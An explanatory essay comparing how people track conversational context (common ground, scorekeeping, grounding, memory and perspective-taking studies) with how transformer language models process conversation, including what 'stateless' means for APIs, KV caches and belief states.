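# Whether Transformer Language Models Can Track Conversational Context as People Do

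## What people track in conversation and how a transformer reads one

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer, introduced by Vaswani and colleagues in 2017. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether these programs can follow a conversation as the people talking to them do. The disagreement is partly about what following a conversation involves and partly about how a transformer works.

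Suppose Mara and Tom are in their office hallway, deciding where to eat that evening. Mara says the Lotus is good and that it is on Mill Street. "Let's go there at seven," says Tom. "Sorry, Hill Street, not Mill Street," says Mara. "Up the hill? My knee is bad today," says Tom, and Mara answers, "Then the pizza place downstairs." "Fine," says Tom. "I'll book it."

Tom's last sentence doesn't mention a place or time, but he and Mara both know what he is going to book. He will book the pizza place, because Mara's last suggestion replaced the Lotus, and the time is still seven, because changing the restaurant didn't change it. "There" meant the Lotus when Tom said it but would mean the pizza place if he said it now. The Lotus's location on Hill Street no longer matters to the plan, but it would matter again if the pizza place were full. Tom never said that his knee was a reason to avoid the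 Lotus, but Mara immediately understood it that way. "Downstairs" identifies a restaurant only to someone who knows which building Tom and Mara are in.

### What Mara and Tom keep track of

Philosophers use the term "common ground" for the information that the two of them can rely on. According to Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), a proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. To accept something is to treat it as true, which one can do without believing it. For example, if Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, Bob may still accept the description because he can tell which man she means. In the hallway, dinner at the Lotus at seven becomes common ground once Mara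 answers Tom's proposal by correcting only the street, but it stops being common ground a moment later.

Common ground also determines what words like "there" refer to. In *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) give the example of choosing a restaurant. If someone opens a conversation with "We should go there" and nothing has settled where "there" is, the conversation breaks down.

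The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses an example to show why the clauses about what everyone believes matter. Betty emails Fred and Barney to say that she will be in town. If she emails them separately, both men know she will be there, but neither can count on the other knowing it, whereas each can if she sends one email to both.

Nobody holds an endless series of beliefs in mind. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calculates that even the first four steps of the series come to thirty propositions for two people and 340 for four. A formulation that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis avoids this problem. People need only a shared basis, which is an event or circumstance that each of them knows about and that indicates to each that the others know about it too. For Mara and Tom, the basis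 is mostly what they have said to each other, but it need not be talk. In one of Stalnaker's examples, two people are sitting in a room when the lights go out. It immediately becomes common ground that the lights have gone out. If both already took it for granted that the clocks stop when the lights go out, it also becomes common ground that the clocks have stopped.

Common ground in this sense is a body of information. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) describes a record that holds more than this, and compares it to the score in baseball. In baseball, the score at any moment, including strikes, balls and outs, determines what counts as correct play next, and the rules specify how the players' actions change the score. Lewis held that a conversation also has a score, which includes what the speakers presuppose, which things are most salient, how precise they are being and what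 plan they have made. If the score is *s* and the conversation then takes the course *c*, the next score is *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *c*). Lewis allowed that the rules may be too loose to fix *s*′ exactly and may only narrow it to a set of possible scores. When Mara proposes the pizza place, her remark changes the place in the plan and leaves the hour as it was.

When a speaker says something that requires a missing entry in the score, the entry is usually added, which Lewis called accommodation. This is a big difference from baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules and the count stays at three. "The pizza place downstairs" presupposes that there is a pizza place downstairs, and if Tom had not known of it, he would take it as given from then on unless he objected. Plans grow the same way. In Lewis's example, two people are plotting a theft, and when one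 tells the other to drive the getaway car up to the side gate, a getaway car becomes part of the plan unless the other objects.

Even a string of unconnected remarks could have a score of this kind. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012; working paper 1996) organizes the scoreboard around the questions under discussion. Roberts models a question as a set of alternatives, roughly its possible answers, and counts an utterance as relevant if it addresses the current question. Here the question is where to eat, and "My knee is bad today" addresses it by counting against any restaurant up a hill. A remark about the longest road in the country would not address it, as Sterken and Kirkpatrick observe about a similar conversation.

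All of this describes the record after people have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, studied how people reach that understanding, a process they call grounding. They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. First, a speaker presents an utterance. Then the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The contribution is complete only when both believe that the partner has understood well enough for current purposes. In one recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have "a j- car". She asks, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that he had not succeeded in asking her the question until he confirmed what he had said, even though he had already uttered it.

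Evidence of understanding can be a nod or an "uh huh", continued attention, or simply a next turn that makes sense as a reply. Tom's "Up the hill?" is a reply of that sort, since it shows that he caught the corrected street name. Mara's correction fits another of their observations, that speakers prefer to repair their own slips, which usually costs the pair less effort than having the listener do it. (Computer scientists also use "grounding" for tying a system's statements to facts or data. Here the word always has Clark and Brennan's sense.)

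### How a transformer reads the same exchange

Suppose Tom types his half of the conversation to a chatbot, which replies in Mara's place. The program first splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Sterken and Kirkpatrick give the example of "unhappy", which may split into "un" and "happy". The whole exchange is about sixty tokens long, plus a few special tokens that mark who is speaking.

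The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It then runs a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds its result to the vector at every position. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at "there" can hold much more than the word's identity, such as which restaurant it refers to.

Information gets from one position to another through attention. At each position *i* a layer computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query *q*ᵢ, which encodes what the position is seeking, a key *k*ᵢ, which encodes what it has to offer, and a value *v*ᵢ, the content it passes on. To update position *i*, the layer compares its query with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one:

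*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*), where *m* runs over positions 1 to *i*

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer then multiplies each value *v*ⱼ by its weight, sums the results, applies another learned transformation, and adds the output to the residual stream. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, and then a small network processes each position separately. When the model reaches "it" in "I'll book it", one head could place most of its weight on "pizza place" and another on "seven". A dozen or more tokens separate "seven" from "it", but distance alone doesn't prevent a head from linking them.

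A transformer is constrained by the direction in which it reads, because each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The vectors that the model computed at "Mill Street" therefore do not change when the correction arrives, and "Mill Street" stays in the text. A person keeping score might erase the old entry and write in the new one, but a transformer cannot do this. At later positions, it has to compute the current street from a record that contains both.

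At the last position, the model converts the top vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next, so a fifty-token reply takes fifty passes. It stores the keys and values already computed for earlier tokens in a KV cache, which makes generation much faster without changing the result. When Tom sends his next message, the model takes it as input together with all the earlier turns, a contrast with a human partner that Sterken and Kirkpatrick stress. The input and reply together must fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Sixty tokens fill a tiny part of any current model's window.

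Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, text for their own use, before they answer. The trace becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so a model can write down that the plan is now the pizza place at seven and use that line when it writes the reply.

### The case against the models

Set side by side, the two accounts suggest an argument that many critics make in one form or another:

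1. To handle conversational context as people do, a system must keep a record of the conversation and update it as the conversation goes on.
2. It must also perceive the situation that the speakers share.
3. A transformer language model has a finite context window and keeps no persistent state, no running summary of the past that it carries forward from one turn to the next.
4. It does not perceive the shared situation.
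5. So it cannot handle conversational context as people do.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick give the fullest philosophical version of this argument. They do not number its steps this way, but they support each one. They write that language models "lack persistent memory that goes beyond the context", so a model loses the earlier parts of a conversation that outgrows its window. They also hold that models lack pragmatic anchoring, the ability to tie an interpretation to a shared perceptual or social setting. The user has to describe the setting in words, so a prompt serves as both an utterance and a substitute for context. Tom would have to tell a chatbot which building he was in before it could interpret "downstairs". Sterken and Kirkpatrick conclude that current architectures, constraints and affordances "may impose fundamental limitations" on conversational alignment with people. They are "inclined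 to think" that these limitations are insurmountable in principle, "though they might ...".

They measure the models against eleven desiderata, which they call the CONTEXT-ALIGN framework. A conversational system should use the conversation in progress to interpret context-sensitive words such as "here" and "tall". It should manage common ground, which includes keeping each conversation's common ground separate. It should also update the conversational score and follow the question under discussion. It should incorporate repairs and clarifications without making people repeat themselves, and recognize what speakers imply as well as what they state. Its ethical training should not disproportionately impair communication. When the audience or the applicable norms are unclear, it should infer them or ask. It should point out misunderstandings unprompted, let users ask how it understands the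 context, and carry information over from earlier conversations within the limits of privacy.

The list is a good inventory of what Mara and Tom do without effort, but only the items about keeping a record, updating it and drawing on a shared scene are relevant to the argument about architecture. Remembering last week's conversation depends on what the company behind a chatbot chooses to store. Sterken and Kirkpatrick's complaint that models fall back on a bland corporate persona concerns training and the developer's standing instructions, either of which a developer could change without changing the transformer. The paper reports no experiments of its own. The failures it describes are illustrations, such as a model that answers a billing question with advice about a software bug, and the models it names as examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, date from 2023 and 2024.

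Clark reaches a related view from psychology. People build much of their common ground from shared experiences, and chatbots have no childhoods, hometowns or careers to draw on, which limits the personal common ground anyone can establish with them. He suggests that people cope by pretending that the chatbot is a real but nonstandard partner. He adds that a nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can discuss leptons as a colleague would. A few exchanges would settle what the physicist is entitled to assume about the chatbot's knowledge, but the missing shared history is harder to supply.

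Specialists have not settled the question. In *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, a summer-school course in August 2026, Jokinen and Traum asked whether language models can manage grounding and offered two answers. One was a flat no, and several of the failures they listed under it came from a 2023 comparison with ChatGPT. The other was a yes that depended on additions to the model, chiefly knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and their relations, here marked to show what the speakers have grounded so far.

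### Two readings of "as people do"

The argument's conclusion can be a claim about performance, that a model's replies fit the context less well than a person's would, or about process, that the model doesn't arrive at its replies the way a person does, however good they are. The premises support one of these claims much more strongly than the other.

Under Lewis's rule, applying *f* to each move in turn from an opening score *s*₀ gives a score after *n* moves of *s*ₙ = *f*(…*f*(*f*(*s*₀, *c*₁), *c*₂)…, *c*ₙ). The opening score and the full history of moves therefore determine the present score, so far as the rules determine it at all. Someone can keep track of *s*ₙ by revising a stored score at every move, or can keep the history and work out the score whenever it is needed. For example, an umpire who forgot the count after every pitch but had a complete log of the game could still call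 every strikeout correctly.

A transformer with the whole transcript in its window has the information it needs to work out where the conversation stands. Its lack of a persistent state therefore doesn't establish that it tracks context less well than people do. A critic must also show that conversations outgrow the window, or that transformers work out where a conversation stands less reliably than people keep track of it. If the critic claims instead that transformers track context by a different process, the missing state provides most of the support needed, assuming that people really do carry a record forward and revise it.

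People also perceive events that never enter the conversation log. If the lights go out in the hallway, Mara and Tom will both wonder whether the pizza oven downstairs still works, but nothing in the transcript would indicate to a chatbot that it might not. This difference in process also makes the chatbot perform worse than Mara and Tom until Tom mentions the power cut or a sensor reports it.

What a model needs in order to satisfy the process reading depends on what common ground is, and theorists disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views. On the container view, common ground is a set of propositions or possible worlds. On the mentalist view it is a structure of mental states, and on the normative view it is a structure of normative states. The container view does not depend on the inner workings of the parties, but for the same reason it cannot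 distinguish common ground from information that two people merely happen to share, as Fred and Barney do after Betty emails them separately. On a mentalist account such as Stalnaker's, a model takes part in common ground only if it accepts and believes things, and many of the critics would deny that it does.

Lewis defined the scoreboard by its role, as whatever mental representations register the score in the way the rules require, and declined to say what those representations are. His definition would include a system that rebuilds the score from a transcript at every turn, as long as the right values appear inside it at the right time and one is willing to call its internal states mental representations. Experiments can test whether the right values appear.

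The performance reading also involves comparing the models with a human standard, which is lower than the formal theories suggest. Stalnaker's definition and Lewis's scoreboard describe a record that the speakers agree on. But Clark and Brennan hold that understanding can never be perfect and that people settle for enough to get on with what they are doing.

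## How well people themselves track context

To measure how well people keep track of a conversation, psychologists have asked them to write down one they have just had. In other experiments, they have tracked a listener's eyes while a partner who could see less of the scene gave instructions, or recorded how two people named the same odd shapes again and again.

### How much of a conversation people remember

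In *Conversational Memory* (1984), Stafford and Daly had people talk freely for seven minutes and asked them five minutes later to recall the conversation. They scored recall in idea units, the smallest pieces of meaning that carry information or feeling, and gave credit for the gist. On average, the 128 participants recalled 10% of the units. Individual scores ranged from 0% to 40%, according to Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin's review *How We Remember Conversation* (2018).

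Other studies have found similar levels of recall. Samp and Humphreys (2007) reported that people recalled 14% of five-minute problem-solving conversations, also after a five-minute delay. Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) found that people recalled about 10% immediately after a conversation and 4% a month later, when they also made more inferences and more mistakes.

Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, got somewhat higher figures from 20 groups of three young adults. In each group, every pair talked for five minutes while the third person sat just as close, playing computer chess. Everyone then watched a 20-minute video and, in a surprise test, had ten minutes to write out each conversation word for word. The conversations averaged about 1,000 words and the written versions 288. Speakers recalled 30% of their own idea units, the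 people they had been talking to recalled 23% of those same units, and the chess players recalled 12%.

Only 12% of idea units were recalled by both partners, and 59% were recalled by neither. If common ground included only what both partners could write down afterwards, very little of a conversation would remain in it after half an hour. But about 95% of what people did write, excluding their own commentary, matched the recording, and those who had taken part in the conversation named the right speaker 96% of the time.

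Other studies suggest that people's memory of conversations is less accurate. Ross and Sicoly tested people after three or four days and found that only 56% of the statements they attributed to their partners were accurate. Some of the errors were inferences that people had drawn themselves and now remembered hearing. *The accuracy of mothers' memories of conversations with their preschool children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999) found that mothers were poor at remembering who had said what and how they had got information out of the child. Forgetting how the information was obtained matters in court, because a prompted answer deserves less trust than a volunteered one.

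People generally remember the gist of a conversation longer than its wording. John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, testified in 1973 that Nixon had said "a million dollars is no problem". On the White House tapes, Nixon says that you could get a million dollars in cash, eight days later than Dean remembered. The psychologist Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes and concluded that Dean had many details wrong but the fundamentals right.

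These percentages come mostly from free recall, in which people get no prompts, and they understate what people retain. Benoit and Benoit (1988) found in *Conversational memory employing cued and free recall* that people recalled about five times as much when given cues. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin also describe a study by Hjelmquist in which participants could tell exact transcriptions of their conversation from paraphrases. The participants must have remembered some of the wording, even if they could not have produced it unaided.

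Poor recall afterwards also doesn't mean poor tracking at the time. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin point out that taking part in a conversation and remembering it later make different demands on memory. Tom has to know now that the plan is pizza at seven, but by tomorrow he can forget that Mara first said Mill Street. What people remember also seems to depend on how they processed it during the conversation. In *Linguistic features of spontaneous speech predict conversational recall*, Diachek and Brown-Schmidt (2024) studied 59 pairs and found that both partners were more likely to recall an utterance that came with an "um" or an acknowledgement such as "okay" or "yeah".

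### Whose view a listener takes

Recall tests come too late to show whether listeners use common ground while they are working out what a speaker means. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested this with a method now called the director task. A participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots, and the director, an assistant with a script, told the participant which objects to move. Some slots were closed on the director's side. Participants knew this because they had played the director once in practice. In one array the participant could see three candles and the director only the two larger ones. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see. A listener who searched only the common ground would never consider the smallest of the three.

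The 20 participants did consider the hidden object. They looked at it more often than at an irrelevant object, such as a toy monkey, in the same slot, and they took an average of 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object (the medians differed by 0.7 seconds). They reached for the hidden object in 23% of these trials and moved it in 17%. In a second experiment, 40 new participants hid the objects themselves before the director gave any instructions, and they still reached for them 20% of the time.

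Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes interpret a speaker's words from their own view first, then use what they know about the speaker to correct that interpretation. They acknowledged that their data also fit a weaker conclusion, that common ground makes listeners less likely to consider an object the speaker can't see but doesn't rule it out. The task was also hard because the candle hidden from the director fitted the word "small" better than the one the director meant.

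In *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) removed that advantage by making the object hidden from the speaker identical to the one both people could see. When the speaker mentioned "the red triangle" and the listener could see two, listeners favored the shared triangle from the earliest moments, although the hidden one still distracted them. A defender of Keysar's view could reply that the instruction was ambiguous to the listener, and that this ambiguity prompted listeners to think about what the speaker could see.

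Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, used unambiguous instructions to test whether listeners take the speaker's perspective into account. Their 16 listeners heard instructions such as "pick up the big duck" while looking at a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. People tend to say "big" when there is a smaller thing of the same kind, so a listener who shares all four objects with the speaker has to wait for the word "duck" to know which object is meant. But when a cover hid the small box from the speaker, listeners looked at the big duck before the noun could have guided them. They could still see both pairs themselves, so they must have been using what the speaker could see.

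Ignoring all private knowledge would also be a bad strategy for listeners. Brown-Schmidt, Gunlogson and Tanenhaus observed that questions typically ask about something the listener knows and the speaker doesn't. Taking part in a conversation also seems to help people use common ground. In an earlier experiment by Brown-Schmidt, people used it successfully during live conversation, but new participants who heard recordings of those conversations did not.

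Listeners do worse when the speaker's view contradicts their own. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, had a speaker plan a description of one picture on a screen and then look away. While she looked away, the listener saw another picture change, and then had to interpret a description that fitted the old display. Listeners identified the target early only when both the old and new displays allowed it, and a conflict between the displays slowed them down.

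*Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction* (Brilmayer, Georgis and Schumacher, 2026) describes a simple face-to-face version with 26 listeners, who looked less at the hidden duplicates than at the other objects they had not been asked to move. The duplicates stayed in the same slots for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, so listeners may just have learned to ignore those slots. According to Brilmayer and colleagues, researchers now generally accept that the timing varies with the task, the context, the listener's culture and how much attention the listener can spare. Listeners may also adjust to how much help they expect. *Pooling the ground* reports an experiment in which people relied on their own viewpoint more often when they believed their partner was a live person, who could ask a question if something went wrong, than when they believed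 the partner was simulated.

### How two people settle on a name

People are much more impressive at building up names together. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) describes an unpublished experiment by Stellmann and Brennan in which pairs, separated by a screen, matched a dozen cards showing abstract figures. One woman first called a figure a candle. Her partner couldn't find it, and they needed 16 turns to agree that it looked like someone in bell bottoms doing a split in the air. By the fourth round they were calling it "the bell bottomed jumper", while another pair was calling the same figure "the anchor".

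Then the pairs swapped partners. The first woman went back to a long, hesitant description, with the candle as an alternative, instead of offering her new partner "the bell bottomed jumper", which had just worked with her old one. They eventually settled on "anchor", the name he had used in the other room. The remaining two took 27 turns to arrive at "bell-bottom anchor". When the original pairs reunited for the last four rounds, they went straight back to their old names for the figure.

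Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) developed the standard explanation of why such descriptions shorten, which they called the principle of least collaborative effort. Partners try to minimize their combined effort in making themselves understood. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* notes that a speaker may therefore work harder on a message to save the listener trouble. A long description is worth the effort in the first round, and once the partner has accepted it, a few words are enough.

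Brennan and Clark (1996) called the resulting agreement a conceptual pact, in which two people agree, for now, to think of the thing in a certain way. They too found that speakers reconsider their terms when they switch to a new partner. The pacts are not very binding. Ibarra and Tanenhaus, whose work the editorial *Models of Reference* summarizes, found that partners switch easily between naming a part for what it looks like (a "wrench") and for what it serves as (a "leg").

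### A model of the partner or a memory of the partner

Psychologists disagree about why the woman stops using "the bell bottomed jumper". Pickering and Garrod attribute most coordination to priming, in which hearing a word makes a person more likely to use it. But priming alone would have made her more likely to keep the name she had just been using successfully, so her memory must have linked the name to the partner as well as to the figure.

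On the classic view, which goes back to Clark and Marshall, speakers keep a representation of what they share with each partner. It is something like a diary of occasions when speaker, listener and object were openly present together, and speakers consult it when choosing their words. Horton and Gerrig think speakers can mostly rely on ordinary memory instead. People associate things with the person they experienced them with, so seeing that person again automatically brings those things to mind. On their account, the return of the woman's first partner reminded her of the bell bottoms, without her having to work out what he knew.

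If Horton and Gerrig are right, people should be worse at tailoring their words to a partner when their memories of two partners are easy to confuse. *What's New to You?*, a study of preschoolers, cites an experiment in which speakers adapted more reliably when they had shared pictures of frogs with one partner and fish with the other than when they had shared both kinds with both. The result also fits the classic view, since a diary is harder to search when its entries look alike.

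The memory account has done poorly in a more direct test. In 2007 Horton reported that people named a picture 86 milliseconds faster when they were sitting next to the person with whom they had earlier come across the word. Brown-Schmidt and Horton (2014), in *The Influence of Partner-Specific Memory Associations on Picture Naming*, tried three times to reproduce this. They found an advantage of 3 milliseconds in the first experiment and small, nonsignificant differences in the opposite direction in the other two, one of which used Horton's original materials and three times as many participants. People could usually still say which partner went with which word, so the associations existed but did not speed up naming. This counts against the idea that a partner's mere presence makes words come faster, though choosing a description for someone is a different task from naming a picture beside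 them.

Partner swaps alone can't show which account is right. Keysar argued in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) that an experiment on common ground must hold the information constant and vary only whether it is shared. The swap comes close to this, because the woman knew as much about the figure in round five as in round four. But a new partner is also a new memory cue, so both accounts predict that she will change her wording. Horton and Brennan take a position between the two accounts. They think speakers represent something about their partners, but that it is simple and is recalled through ordinary memory processes.

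This dispute matters because the process-based argument against transformers assumes that people carry a conversational score forward and revise it. If Horton and Gerrig are right, a speaker may have no up-to-date account of what her partner knows. She recalls the relevant facts when she needs them, prompted by her partner's presence. That makes her more like a system that looks facts up on demand, as a transformer can with attention, than one that keeps a running record.

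This evidence narrows the gap between people and models but doesn't close it. A person's memories outlast the conversation and change as she uses them, so she does carry something forward, even if it isn't a neat running record. The evidence also concerns what people know about their partners, so we can learn little from it about how Tom knows that dinner is still at seven after the restaurant has changed. He may well keep the time in mind throughout.

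### What to ask of a model

By the human standard, a chatbot in Mara's place should know that the plan is pizza at seven. We don't expect people to reproduce her exact words, though a transformer can do so easily with the transcript in its context window. A chatbot should also be able to settle on a name for something with one user, shorten it as they talk, and start again with a fuller description for someone else. Researchers have begun to test language models on such reference games.

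A model should also cope with its own mistakes, because people make many. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites work by Dingemanse and colleagues which found that someone in a conversation starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and in similar ways across widely separated languages. A listener who picks up the wrong candle usually has a partner across the table who can point out the mistake. A model that misunderstood no more often than people do, but never noticed or asked, would still be a worse partner than a person.

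## What it means to call a language model stateless

The third premise of the case against the models is that a transformer keeps no persistent state, and people often shorten this to the statement that language models are stateless. They use the word for three different claims:

- The service that runs the model keeps nothing from one call to the next.
- The probabilities that the model gives for the next token depend only on its weights (the numbers that training fixed) and on the tokens in its input.
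- Nothing inside the model represents where the conversation currently stands.

Of the three claims, only the one about what the model represents would show that it can't follow a conversation, and the other two don't imply that claim. A chess program might take a list of all the moves in a game, replay them on an internal board, report whether White is in check, and shut down. It would keep nothing between runs, and its answer would depend only on its code and the list, but it would briefly hold the complete position during every run. From here on, "stateless" refers only to the claims about the service and the probabilities.

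### What the service keeps

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which other programs call Claude is stateless by default, so the calling program sends the full conversation history with each request. The program's developer can also write some of Claude's earlier replies. A chatbot could therefore continue a conversation in which it appears to have recommended the Lotus to Tom, even though no model produced that recommendation.

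A company can store conversations so that callers don't have to resend the transcript, without changing the model. Anthropic is testing message threads, in which the service holds the conversation and the caller sends only what is new. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", but it also offers stored conversations that a program can resume in another session or on another device. The model still needs the transcript as input, and when a caller continues from a stored response, OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain again.

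The input may also contain text the user can't see. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that recent Claude models keep their reasoning traces from earlier turns in the input by default, and OpenAI returns encrypted traces that callers can send back. If a chatbot wrote in its trace that Tom's knee ruled out anything uphill, that note could still be in its input three turns later, though Tom never saw it.

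### What the output depends on

The same input can still get different replies, because the program that runs the model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Tom could send the same message twice and get two different answers.

In practice, even the probabilities can vary slightly because computers round numbers as they add them. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A busy service processes many users' requests in one batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the processor groups its additions, which can change the output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that outputs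 also vary when people run a model on their own hardware with standard open-source software. So Tom's reply can depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service. This variation is noise, and the model can't use it to remember anything about him.

### Belief states

Critics who say that a transformer has no belief state are using a term with an exact definition. A belief state is a summary of the past that contains everything in it that bears on predicting the future. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define it for sequences of tokens. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ be the tokens so far, and let *b*ₜ = *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be something computed from them. Then *b*ₜ is a belief state if, for every function φ that assigns a number to each possible continuation,

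E[φ(continuation) | *b*ₜ] = E[φ(continuation) | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ]

Here E denotes expected value. (Strictly, φ must be bounded and measurable, and the equation may fail for histories with probability zero.) For example, if φ is 1 when the word "Lotus" occurs in the next fifty tokens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability that "Lotus" occurs in those tokens. The equation requires this probability to be the same whether it is calculated from the summary alone or from the whole transcript. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. If you toss a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails so far are a sufficient statistic for predicting the next tosses, because knowing their order wouldn't improve the prediction.

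This definition requires more than Lewis's scoreboard does. Tom might tease Mara next week for getting the street wrong, so a belief state for their conversation has to include the fact that she first said Mill Street, even though her mistake no longer affects the plan. A person who has forgotten the exact wording of a remark doesn't meet the definition if someone might still quote it.

The definition of a belief state doesn't require the summary to be short. A complete transcript counts, since nothing predicts the future better than the whole past. Critics who say that a transformer has no belief state must therefore mean that it has no compact one.

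Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a transformer will form a compact state. Teoh and colleagues point out that a transformer can look up earlier tokens through attention, so training it to predict the next token puts no pressure on it to pack everything relevant into the vector at the latest position. They added a second training task, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the transformer's next top-layer vector from its current one and the next token. They proved that if a model does both tasks perfectly, the vector at each position is a belief state. Roughly, this means one could keep generating text from that vector, computing each new vector from the previous one and the token just generated, without looking back at the transcript.

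They tested the method on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan, where the right summary of a journey is the intersection it has reached. An ordinary transformer and one with the extra training both predicted legal turns 100% of the time. The researchers also gave each model pairs of different routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A model that tracked only its location would continue both routes identically. The ordinary transformer did so in 65% of cases, and the one with extra training did so in 71%. When the researchers forced random detours, the ordinary transformer still completed 85% of its journeys legally, and the one with extra training completed 95%.

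The two models are equally stateless, because the extra training changes neither the transformer's design nor the way it runs, but they differ in how well they condense the past. Researchers therefore can't infer how well a model does this from its statelessness and have to measure it. The gains from the extra training were much smaller on ordinary language. In models with 1.3 billion weights, it raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%.

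### Storing the state or working it out again

As with Lewis's conversational score, the starting point and the full history determine any state that changes step by step. Such a state follows the rule

*s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is whatever has just happened. Applying *f* to each event in turn amounts to applying a single function *g* to the whole history:

*s*ₜ = *g*(*s*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

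A system can therefore recompute the state instead of storing it if it has the history and can compute *g*. The history must include every event that affected the state, so choices that nobody wrote down may be a problem. Computing *g* may also be too hard for a transformer when the chain of changes is long. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer's number of layers limits how well it can track a state.

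Suppose Tom is booking a table at a pizza place through its chatbot. He asks for a table for two at seven, then asks to make it half past, and then writes that two more people are coming. The chatbot could keep a running record of the booking. After his first message, the record is two people at 7:00. The second message changes it to two people at 7:30, and the third to four people at 7:30. To make each update, the chatbot needs only the old record and the new message, and it can then discard the message.

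The other way is to keep all three messages and no record. To find the time after the third message, the system looks for the latest message that mentions a time. That message says "half past", so the system also needs the "seven" in the first message to get 7:30. To find the size of the party, it adds the two people in the third message to the two in the first. The result is again four people at 7:30.

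Rereading takes more work. After three messages, the rereading system has processed six in all (one, then two, then three). After *n* messages it has processed *n*(*n* + 1)/2, while the system with a running record has processed *n*. But the rereading system can still retrieve the time Tom first asked for. The two systems also go wrong in different ways. If the system with a running record mistakenly writes down three people, the mistake stays until someone corrects it. The rereading system can miscount on one turn and get it right on the next, but it can also make a new mistake on any turn.

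### Throwing away the cache

The KV cache saves a transformer from processing the whole text again for each new token. The cache holds no information that is missing from the tokens, so discarding it and recomputing it from them doesn't change the model's predictions.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models from four families, with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. They asked each model to explain in simple terms why the sky is blue and had it generate 30 tokens twice, once using its cache as usual and once without a cache, processing the entire text again for every token. Both runs used greedy decoding, which eliminates random choice by always picking the most probable token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

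Thirty tokens from one prompt would be weak evidence on their own, but the result is expected from the transformer's design. Each layer uses fixed weights to compute its keys and values from the residual stream, which is itself computed from the tokens using fixed weights. The cache therefore adds no information beyond the tokens.

Recomputation has to repeat exactly the same operations. In Gemma 3 4B, the largest of the six models, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues used a simple procedure that ignored these windows, the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the same as guessing.

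Rounding can also make a model's output depend on whether it uses a cache. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without the cache. With 16-bit numbers, a common format for running these models, every pair of outputs differed somewhere. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because their measure of how far the probabilities diverged averages more than 10 in one experiment and about 0.1 in another. With the more precise 32-bit format, no tokens changed in 600 examples per model. They conclude that the two methods are mathematically equivalent and that rounding causes all of the difference. At 16 bits, then, the only thing the cache carries forward that isn't in the tokens is accumulated rounding error.

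Companies that sell access to models rely on this equivalence. Anthropic can keep a customer's cached keys and values in memory between requests, for five minutes by default, and says this doesn't affect the responses. The service therefore does keep something between calls, but losing it only makes later requests slower and more expensive.

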